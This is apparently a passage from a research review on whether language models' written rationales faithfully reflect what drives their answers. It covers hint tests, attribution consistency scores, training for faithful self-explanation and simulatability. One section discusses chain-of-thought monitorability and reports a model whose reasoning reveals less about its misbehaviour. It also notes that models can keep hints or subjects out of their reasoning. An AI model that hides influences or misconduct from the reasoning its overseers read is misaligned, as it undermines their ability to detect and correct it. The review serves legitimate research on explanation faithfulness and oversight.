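They also used gradients to check whether the same input words mattered to both the answer and the rationale, and the T5 models did reasonably well on this too. They regard both results as minimum requirements for faithfulness. The noise test is fairly easy to pass because any two outputs of a model will deteriorate together once the input is unreadable, so a mismatch would have been more informative than the match they found.

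### Why a rationale can pass one test and fail another

Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write "people keep food in the kitchen of a house", and the model then picks "house". If cutting that sentence changes the answer back to "backpack", the rationale influenced the answer and passes the first kind of test. It still fails the hint test, because it doesn't mention the professor.

Conversely, a rationale can name a real cause of the answer without affecting the answer itself. A model might pick "backpack" immediately and then explain that the man is going on a hike. Changing the hike to a stay at home changes the answer, but removing the explanation doesn't, because the model had chosen the answer before writing it.

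Zaman and Srivastava separate the two routes by combining hinted and unhinted versions of the question and the rationale. All the rationales in this part of their analysis leave out the hint. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Question | Rationale | Probability of "house" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.07 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
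| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

The direct effect of the hint is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23. Its indirect effect, through the rationale, is 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.38. If the rationale did not affect the answer, the indirect effect would be about zero.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. The direct effect was mostly larger for the metadata, which gives the answer, and the indirect effect was mostly larger for the black squares. But for Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata was negative, so the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

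Other tests gave similar results. Zaman and Srivastava took the rationales that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots, leaving the hint in the question. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. Where Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test could be applied to that model's failed rationales, at least half passed, though some may have passed by accident.

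Zaman and Srivastava conclude that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a rationale unfaithful. They are right that such a rationale may still have determined the answer. Their argument that no short explanation can list every influence is less persuasive here, because the test keeps only questions where the hint changed the answer. Apart from chance switches, the hint was decisive. Someone who read the sentence about the kitchen would wrongly expect the model to choose "house" without the hint as well. Normalized simulatability gain measures how well explanations support such predictions. For a reader who wants to know what would change the answer, omitting the hint is a serious fault, whether or not it counts as unfaithful.

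The choice of test should depend on what the reader needs to know. Editing the rationale shows whether the model used what it wrote, which matters to someone who plans to find and correct errors in the reasoning. Editing the question shows whether the rationale mentions a particular influence on the answer, which matters to someone looking for bias. A study that runs only one of these tests should not report a general faithfulness score.

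### Do these tests suit self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that a language model writes about itself. They make three main objections to tests that edit the input:

- **Randomness.** Answers and explanations vary between runs, so a change after an edit may mean nothing.
- **Sensitivity to wording.** Removing a comma can change an answer. The tests assume that similar inputs lead to similar decisions, and this often fails.
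- **Stored knowledge.** A model may ignore the input and answer from memory, or keep predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses it.

Random variation and sensitivity to wording are real sources of error in these tests, but a researcher can measure both. Rerunning the unedited question shows how often the answer changes by chance. Adding a neutral sentence, such as "A Stanford professor wrote this question", shows how often it changes when the added text contains no hint. If 25% of answers switch to the hinted option with the hint and 6% do so with the neutral sentence, the hint has an effect that randomness and wording can't explain. Many published tests should have used more of these controls, but neither source of error justifies abandoning the tests.

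The third objection applies mainly to erasure tests. It is much weaker against hint tests, which add information, and it doesn't apply when a hint has been shown to change the answer. Tutek and colleagues designed their method to address this problem by trying to remove the stored knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if an answer stays the same after its supposed reasons are removed, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

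They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. If this is true, we should expect explanations to fail the tests often, but it doesn't show that the tests are invalid. The argument also matters less for explain-then-predict, where the model reads its own rationale before answering, so the rationale can affect the answer without any introspection.

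Their point about artificial inputs is harder to answer. Text written by a language model may contain patterns that another model can exploit, and a model could learn to mention planted hints while omitting other influences. Passing the test is therefore less informative than failing it, because a rationale that omits a hint that changed the answer is definitely incomplete, while one that mentions the hint only shows that the model reports hints of that kind. Varying the hints and testing realistic concepts, as Matton and colleagues do, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

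Herrewijnen and colleagues ran no experiments. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their position needs a workable test of faithfulness. Their objections are best read as a list of controls to add.

### Models that need less written reasoning

Rationale-editing tests are likely to give worse results as models improve because, as Lanham and colleagues saw in 2023, a model needs its rationale less when it can work out the answer without writing anything.

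In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. They measured it indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models could do more without a chain of thought when the base model, before any further training, had lower perplexity, meaning it was better at predicting text. Some changes to model architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

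They call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading laboratories to publish the same comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on its tests of models before release.

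Monitorability is related to faithfulness but distinct from it. A chain of thought can reveal that a model intends to cheat on a test while giving a poor account of how it does the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* holds that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. This could be true even if many rationales fail a hint test. But the advantage is smaller for at least one recent model, OpenAI's Astra, whose system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that its chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

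If a model performs better without written reasoning, cutting its rationale is more likely to leave its answer unchanged. Hint tests are less trustworthy when a model has more control over its reasoning, because a model that can keep a subject out of its reasoning on request may also be able to leave out a hint, or to mention one because training rewarded that.

Anyone testing a current model should therefore record its direct answers first and report results separately for questions it can and can't answer without reasoning. A strong model will almost certainly pick "backpack" without a rationale, so cutting its rationale for that question would reveal very little. Changing the hike to a stay at home would still be worth trying.

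## Checking rationales against attributions, and training them to be faithful

Researchers can also use saliency maps to check a rationale. They measure how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the rationale, then compare the two sets of scores. They don't need to invent a hint or decide which part of the question to change. Wiegreffe and colleagues' gradient check on T5 was an early version of this method. Later methods turn the comparison into a single score for each rationale, which researchers can train a model to raise.

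### CC-SHAP step by step

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduces CC-SHAP, a measure based on SHAP scores. It works whether the model writes its rationale before or after the answer.

1. Compute a SHAP score for each token of the question, showing how much it contributed to the answer.
2. Divide each score by the sum of all the scores' absolute values. The resulting shares can be negative.
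3. Do the same for every token of the rationale, so that each one has its own set of shares over the question.
4. Average those shares over the whole rationale.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the answer's shares a and the rationale's average shares e:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σeⱼ²)

A score of 1 means the two sets of shares have identical proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposites.

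Suppose the model picks "backpack" and then writes a two-token rationale, "holds food". The numbers are invented, and three words represent the whole question.

| Word | SHAP score for "backpack" | Share | Share for "holds" | Share for "food" | Rationale's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hike | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| food | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ready | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

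The numerator is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.00 = 0.30, and the denominator is √0.46 × √0.65 = 0.547, so the score is about 0.55. "Hike" contributed most to the answer and very little to the rationale. A rationale with average shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would have scored 0.94.

Parcalabescu and Frank approximate the SHAP scores by sampling 2p + 1 subsets for an input of p tokens, so a 16-token question needs 33 subsets. One example still takes about four minutes.

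Researchers applied CC-SHAP and several editing tests to 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The CC-SHAP scores were low, with averages from −0.11 to 0.18 for explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI. The chat versions of Llama-2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the base versions, but there was no clear pattern for Falcon models or for model size.

The editing tests gave very different results for the same model and data. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of Llama-2-7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2's answers almost never changed after an edit, so it passed either nearly all or nearly none of the time, depending on whether a test counted an unchanged answer as faithful.

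CC-SHAP can still score a model that ignores edits, but a high score doesn't mean that the model reasons well. On ComVE, where the model has to spot which of two sentences goes against common sense, GPT-2 had the highest of the 11 models' CC-SHAP scores for chain of thought, at 0.35. But it got only 49% of the questions right, and guessing would get 50%.

### Consistency is not faithfulness

CC-SHAP depends on which input words helped to produce a rationale, not on what the rationale claims. Suppose the word "hike" determined the answer, but the model writes "the hike made no difference". That rationale could still score well, because "hike" also helped to produce it.

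A faithful rationale could also score badly. Much of any sentence consists of words like "a" and "to", which depend more on grammar than on the reasons for the answer, and averaging over them may pull the score towards zero. This casts doubt on Parcalabescu and Frank's view that similar contributions are a necessary condition for faithfulness.

The main objection is that agreement between an answer and its rationale shows only consistency. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the attribution is itself faithful, and attribution methods often disagree. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this, and describe both CC-SHAP and all the editing tests as measures of self-consistency, because none of them examines the processes inside the model. A model could use different parameters to answer and to explain, and still look consistent from outside. Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP comes closer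 to the model's workings than tests that compare outputs.

This criticism seems right about CC-SHAP but too harsh on hint tests, since a rationale that omits a hint that decided the answer is incomplete regardless of what happened inside the model.

Bhan and colleagues, who developed Self-AMPLIFY, published *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* in 2025. The paper compares what a rationale says with an interpretation of the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Unlike CC-SHAP, this method takes the rationale's content into account. But the interpretation can be wrong too, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the rationale is unfaithful.

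### A larger benchmark with two attribution methods

CC-SHAP is too slow for large experiments, so Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced SHAP with two faster methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients. The second method adds up gradients while the input changes in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real text. Their benchmark contains over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama-3 models on four multiple-choice tests. One of the tests, ECQA, uses questions from CommonsenseQA, so the results apply to questions like the one about the hike.

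The model answered each question and then wrote five explanations. Admoni and colleagues compared the attribution for the answer with the attribution for each explanation in two ways. Cosine similarity works as in CC-SHAP, while Spearman rank correlation considers only the order of the words by importance. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA:

| Attribution method | Mean cosine similarity | Rank correlation: worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
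|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

By rank correlation, explanations look much more consistent with integrated gradients than with LIME. By cosine similarity, they look less consistent.

Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it varies more between the five explanations, which they take as a sign that it separates good explanations from bad ones. But noise in the attributions could also cause this variation. If the differences were real, the same explanations should tend to score well under both attribution methods.

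LIME and integrated gradients appear to agree no more than chance when ranking explanations, though the paper calls their agreement moderate. Across 10,880 ECQA questions, they chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would have the same item on top one time in five, and their top threes would share an average of 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 items, which is 60% of three.

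Consistency was also unrelated to whether the answer was right. With LIME, the mean rank correlation on ECQA was 0.186 for the larger model's correct answers and 0.182 for its wrong ones, so a low score doesn't help detect mistakes.

Because attribution methods disagree, Admoni and colleagues advise researchers to choose the one whose assumptions suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it means a consistency score is hard to interpret unless researchers name the attribution method they used and justify the choice.

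### Training explanations to match an attribution

They also used the scores to select training data. For each question, they took the explanations with the highest and lowest rank correlations. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one.

For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA with LIME, training on both the best and the rejected explanations raised the mean rank correlation from 0.182 to 0.206. Training on only the best ones lowered it to 0.107, so the rejected explanations were evidently necessary for the gain. The paper reports gains as percentages, which can be misleading when scores are close to zero. On ARC-Easy, for example, the 92.6% improvement for the worst explanations was a rise from −0.019 to 0.018.

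DPO had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation for its worst explanations went from 0.108 to 0.109, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

The gains mostly disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different attribution method. After training with integrated gradients on ECQA, the mean rank correlation measured with LIME barely changed for either Llama model. Admoni and colleagues don't think the models were exploiting quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though they had trained the models only on rank correlation. But both measures use the same attribution scores, so a model that exploited quirks in those scores could improve on both.

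Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used an attribution method to create one-word explanations and trained chat models on them. Faithfulness improved across three classification tasks and three explanation styles, and there were signs that the gains carried over to longer explanations and new tasks. This transfer is broader than what Admoni and colleagues found, but naming the right word is much easier than writing a true sentence about why it mattered.

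### Guiding the explanation without training

*Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) computes an attribution map for the model's answer, then uses the map to adjust the model's attention while it writes the explanation. If the map for the hike question gave "hike" a high score, the adjustment could make the model draw more on that word when explaining its choice. The answer comes first and the model's weights don't change, so the method doesn't affect accuracy.

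They report significant improvements across several models, benchmarks and prompts. They tested faithfulness with counterfactuals, which is less circular than checking whether the explanation better matches the map that guided it. The method still depends on that map, and a misleading map could steer the model towards a fluent explanation based on the wrong word.

In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues use neither attribution nor masking. They treat an explanation as faithful if contradicting it shifts the model's prediction, and they use this test to improve explanations. The test's obvious weakness is that a model told that backpacks can't hold food may drop the answer "backpack" because of that statement, even if a backpack's ability to hold food played no part in its original answer.

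### Training on reasoning that lets another model predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write reasoning from which another language model, the simulator, can predict its behaviour:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and record the model's reasoning and answer. Ask again without the cue and record that answer too.
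2. Show the simulator the question with the cue, along with the reasoning and answer it produced. Ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, keep the reasoning as a good example. If not, have the model rewrite its reasoning, for instance to state that the cue influenced it. Allow up to ten attempts to produce a version that lets the simulator predict correctly.
4. Train the model to make the good examples more likely and the failed ones less likely. Repeat for up to six rounds.

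The training doesn't discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a user describes eating a donut that her husband was saving and says she thinks it was no big deal. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed with her. After training, it still agreed with her, but explained that it would normally judge the act wrong and was going along with her opinion.

To score the simulator, they combine recall, the share of influential cues it detects, with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cues it wrongly blames:

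G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

Always blaming the cue or never blaming it gives a G-mean of zero. A recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 2% give a G-mean of 70%.

For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering inference, ethics and law. On SNLI, the inference dataset, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false-positive rate stayed below 3%. In a separate experiment on MMLU, training beat the best prompt by 25 points for a large Qwen3 model. One of the prompts tested described the simulation test to the model in full, so unclear instructions alone do not explain why prompting did worse.

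Training with rewriting took two hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, compared with more than ten hours for reinforcement learning that only chose among the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

Hase and Potts also tried replacing the cues with related questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. This is closer to what a user would want from a rationale, but prediction accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the answers becoming more predictable, since a simulator that didn't see the reasoning improved as well.

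### Explaining a model that is changing

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns a faithfulness test into a reward for reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's behaviour, which is a problem because explanations that were correct when training began may be wrong by the end.

The test is based on Atanasova and colleagues' word insertions. For example, one question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and adding "secretly" might change the answer from wanting to help to wanting to take credit. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Another version adds a user's or teacher's opinion instead of a word.

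Their final measure is a simpler version of Siegel and colleagues' correlation. It considers whether an insertion changed the answer, but not how far it moved the probabilities. Half the insertions in each dataset changed the answer. If an explainer handled 40 of 50 influential insertions and 40 of 50 irrelevant ones correctly, the correlation would be 0.60.

After training with inserted words, the correlation reached 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The paper reports 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions, but gives the same figures for another experiment, so one pair may be an error.

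In the other experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well, but their explanations still left out the insertion's influence. So a model may not mention an influence unprompted, even if it can identify it when asked.

Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to decide which insertions mattered, and did not update these labels during training. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the original model's answers or the trained model's. If they use the original model's, the scores don't measure how well the trained model explains its own answers.

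Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if someone removed a hint, and what the new answer would be. All the training labels described the original model. To limit how far the model's behaviour changed, they minimised

total loss = explanation loss + λ × drift penalty

where the drift penalty grows as the model's answers move away from the original's.

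The trained model described its own current behaviour better than the behaviour in its training labels. On MMLU questions with hints, its statements matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time. Where the two models behaved differently, 79% of the statements matched the trained model's behaviour. The untrained model, given a few examples in the prompt, scored at most 18% on any of the three tasks.

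To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on labels describing the first trained model. This copy predicted the first model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the first model had an advantage in explaining itself.

The result depended on the drift penalty. Without it, the model's behaviour changed much more, and the explanations fit the original model better than the new one. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues controlled how often the training labels matched the model's current behaviour. The model's explanations of itself were good when at least 70% of the labels matched, but not at 60% or below. They also found evidence that the share of matching labels isn't the only factor.

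They then copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured the effects. Copies that moved the model towards a different answer also tended to move its explanation the same way, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the drift penalty. This is better evidence than matching outputs because it suggests that the answer and explanation share some computation. It partly addresses the concern that a model could use separate parameters for each.

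However, the explanations follow a fixed template that states whether the response would change to a given option, and the question specifies which cue to consider. When writing a rationale, a model has to identify the important influences on its own, and Cheah and colleagues found that models could fail at this even when they answered direct questions well.

### Accuracy, transfer and the choice of test

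The four training methods differ in what happened to the model's answers and in how far the improvements carried over.

| Method | Answers | Carried over to | Carried over poorly or not at all to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admoni and colleagues | Accuracy at most about 1 point lower on the dataset used for training | Two other multiple-choice tests | Other attribution methods |
| Hase and Potts | Accuracy usually 1–2 points lower | New cues and three other datasets | Cues arguing against an option; related questions instead of cues |
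| Cheah and colleagues | Change in accuracy not measured | Other datasets | The other kind of insertion |
| Guo and colleagues | Unchanged both with and without the hint on about 80% of questions | Behaviour learned from other training data | Transfer to a different kind of cue not tested |

Accuracy losses can be larger on new datasets. After training on ECQA, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on CODAH, another commonsense test, fell from 81.3% to 77.7%. The drop is a difference of about ten questions, so it may be chance, but it is a reason to check accuracy outside the training data.

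The failures to transfer suggest that models learn to report particular kinds of influence. Hase and Potts tried cues that count against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues that support an option. When Cheah and colleagues trained Llama on inserted words and tested it on opinions, the correlation was 0.178. Training Llama on opinions did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

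All four studies also reported a measure close to their training target. Hase and Potts score reasoning by how well a simulator can use it, and they choose what to train on in the same way. Cheah and colleagues reward individual examples for the same match that their final correlation measures. Guo and colleagues set a somewhat harder test by scoring explanations against behaviour that the training labels didn't describe, but they kept the same questions and template.

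A high score on a faithfulness test is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the model was trained on that test, as Hsia and colleagues showed for erasure scores. Anyone using these methods should keep a different kind of test out of training and measure answer accuracy before and after training. For example, a model trained to mention professors' opinions could be tested on Matton and colleagues' edits to realistic concepts, such as the hike.

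## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

Most faithfulness tests suit either saliency maps or written rationales, but an observer can use either kind of explanation to predict a model's behavior. In a simulation test, the observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a new question, first without the explanation and then with it. The observer may be a person or another language model. If the explanation makes the predictions more accurate, it is useful to that observer.

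Suppose the model chose "backpack" for the hike question, and the new question has the same options but is about a man spending the weekend at home. An observer who has seen only the first answer might guess "backpack" again. A saliency map with a high score for "hike" suggests that the answer will change, while the rationale "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" suggests that it won't. If the model then answers "house", only the map has helped the observer predict the change.

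### Simulatability gain

Researchers repeat this over many questions and compute

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalized gain = (with − without) / (1 − without)

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, observers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% of the time with them, a gain of 9.55 points. Without the explanations they were wrong 27.5% of the time, so the normalized gain, the share of those errors that the explanations removed, is 9.55 / 27.5, or 34.7%.

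Normalizing makes it easier to compare models that differ in how predictable they are, but it magnifies noise when the observer is already accurate. If accuracy starts at 95%, a two-point rise is a normalized gain of 40% and a two-point fall is −40%, though either is a change of four answers on a 200-question test. A study should therefore report both accuracies along with the normalized gain.

### People as observers

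In earlier simulation tests, people could often predict the model correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation. LIME's output, for example, includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it for the test input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to prevent this. Participants never had to predict the output for an input whose explanation they had seen. They first made predictions without explanations, as a baseline. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the correct label did not help. Participants had to make a prediction every time, because otherwise a method could do well by applying only to easy cases.

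Some of the 32 undergraduates who took part predicted how a model would classify sentences from film reviews, and others predicted whether it would classify people in census records as earning more than $50,000. In one kind of test, they studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 with explanations, and then predicted its outputs for the new inputs again. In the other, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an edited version, both before and after seeing an explanation.

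LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the census records and by 1.0 point on the film reviews, each with a margin of error of 9 to 10 points. It may have helped with text, but the study was too small to tell. Of the other four methods, only the one that explains a prediction by showing a similar training example produced a significant gain, of 9.5 points on edited inputs. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

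They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but practice could also have helped, because the round with explanations always came second and participants saw the same inputs in both rounds. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice helped.

Participants also rated the explanations. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, despite its negligible gain there. The ratings did not predict whether a participant's next prediction would be right. One review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and LIME gave tiny weights to all five words it selected. Editing three of those words changed the prediction from positive to negative, which the weights gave no reason to expect.

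### Correcting for leakage

A written rationale can give away the model's answer without any probability attached. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measure this with a T5 model as the observer, which predicts the model's answer to the same question that the rationale explains:

1. The observer predicts the answer from the rationale alone. If it succeeds, the rationale counts as leaking.
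2. It predicts again from the question alone, and from the question and rationale together.
3. The researchers compute the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, and average the two gains with equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak, and they raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 95%. The other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 5 = 19 points, while the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 points.

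They applied this to version 1.0 of CommonsenseQA, with T5 also as the model that answered the questions.

| Source of the rationale | Observer's accuracy with question and rationale | Leakage-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A separate model that writes a rationale for every option | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A separate model that writes before the answer, as in CAGE | 82.2% | 3.8 |
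| One model for both jobs, rationale based on the answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| One model for both jobs, rationale not based on the answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The observer was most accurate with rationales whose adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero, so its raw accuracy is a poor way to rank explanations.

About 85% of the human rationales leaked the answer, which weakens the adjusted score because half of it depends on the remaining 15%, or roughly 140 questions. Three of the researchers also played the observer for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's, at 0.53, but the correlation for whether a rationale helped was only 0.29. When crowd workers rated the rationales, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since most good explanations make the answer obvious.

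### Predicting answers to new questions

Testing an explanation on a different question removes the simplest form of leakage. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had language models write up to ten new questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Precision is the share of those implied answers that match the model's own answers.

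In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, precision was 81.1% for the chains of thought GPT-4 wrote before answering and 83.9% for the explanations it wrote afterward. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 77.3% and 76.8%. Writing the explanation before the answer therefore did not make it clearly more informative.

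Chen and colleagues had no condition without explanations, so these figures are hard to interpret. Averaged over the four combinations, precision was 79.8%, and the models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the explanations had only taught people true facts, people would have predicted correct answers, and those predictions would have been right about three quarters of the time. Precision could therefore be fairly high even if the explanations revealed nothing specific to the model.

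As a check, the model was made to defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows the measure detects bad explanations. But most of those forced explanations were probably false, so the check doesn't show whether precision depends on an explanation being true or on it describing the model.

Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility, since the explanations people preferred were no better at helping them predict the model.

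### A direct comparison in question answering

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports the closest available test of rationales against saliency in question answering. It used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered both questions and explained their answer to the first. An observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to the second.

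To put saliency into words, Hong and Roth scored parts of the passage with MExGen and inserted the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template, which might state that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword the result to make it more fluent.

The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. The last column gives the results of the same test on Llama's answers, with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer.

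| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B, R1 observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Top sentence and word, reworded | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

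Chain of thought was the most useful explanation. It corrected 332 of GPT-5-mini's predictions about Llama and made 43 correct ones wrong. With GPT-5-mini, the top saliency sentence came second, well ahead of the rationales written after the answer, so neither rationales nor saliency was consistently better. Showing the top three sentences raised saliency's average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, but showing only the top word did not help.

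The ranking depends a lot on the observer. With R1 as the observer, the top sentence added only 3.9 points, barely more than the post-hoc rationale. GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama also improved far less when the explanation named the top word as well as the top sentence, although this removed no information. Such a large drop suggests that the format affected its predictions.

Hong and Roth also tested random sentences from the passage, which added 4.5 points for Llama, compared with 16.9 for the sentence MExGen chose. They conclude that the attribution carries information about the model. But that conclusion depends on what else the observer could see. According to the main text, the observer sees the original input, which includes the passage, but the prompts printed in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, where there is one, the explanation.

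If GPT-5-mini was not shown the passage, any quotation from it would help GPT-5-mini predict the model's answer. One of the paper's examples fits this reading. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. From the model's chain of thought, GPT-5-mini learned that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, and it then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

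The sentence MExGen chose may have beaten a random one for a similar reason, since questions about one passage often draw on the same few facts. A fairer test would give the observer the passage in every condition. The hike question has no passage to withhold, so whole sentences may not have the same advantage over words there.

The large gap between chain of thought and post-hoc rationales is also puzzling, because the printed examples are so similar. For a question about an engine patented in 1805, both rationales cite the same statement in the passage, and the chain of thought adds only that the year was not 1804. Chains of thought were longer, averaging 31 to 36 words compared with 21 to 26 for post-hoc rationales, but the top-sentence explanations were just as long. Some rationales were empty or incomplete, which may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues found no such gap on StrategyQA,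 so it is too early to conclude that reasoning written before the answer is generally better for prediction.

### Information about the task or about the model

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers by describing the model or by supplying facts that any competent model would use. Hong and Roth tried to separate these two effects by showing the observer one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers. The table gives the gains in exact matches.

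| Chain of thought written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

They compare the 24.0 points that Llama's reasoning added when predicting Llama with the average of 18.2 it added when predicting the other two models. This exaggerates the difference, because Mistral's answers showed smaller gains whichever model wrote the reasoning. Comparing within a column is better because the observer is then always predicting the same model. A model's own reasoning helped most in every column, but on average it added only about two points more than another model's (21.5 against 19.6). Another model's reasoning therefore gave about nine tenths of the gain.

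They also trained a small Qwen model, the student, to imitate each larger model's answers. One version learned from the answers alone and another from the answers and explanations. At test time, both read the passage and a new question. Learning from chains of thought raised agreement with Llama by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. Post-hoc rationales raised agreement with Llama by 0.5 points and with Mistral by 4.3. Top sentences lowered agreement with Llama by 1.0 point and made no difference for Mistral.

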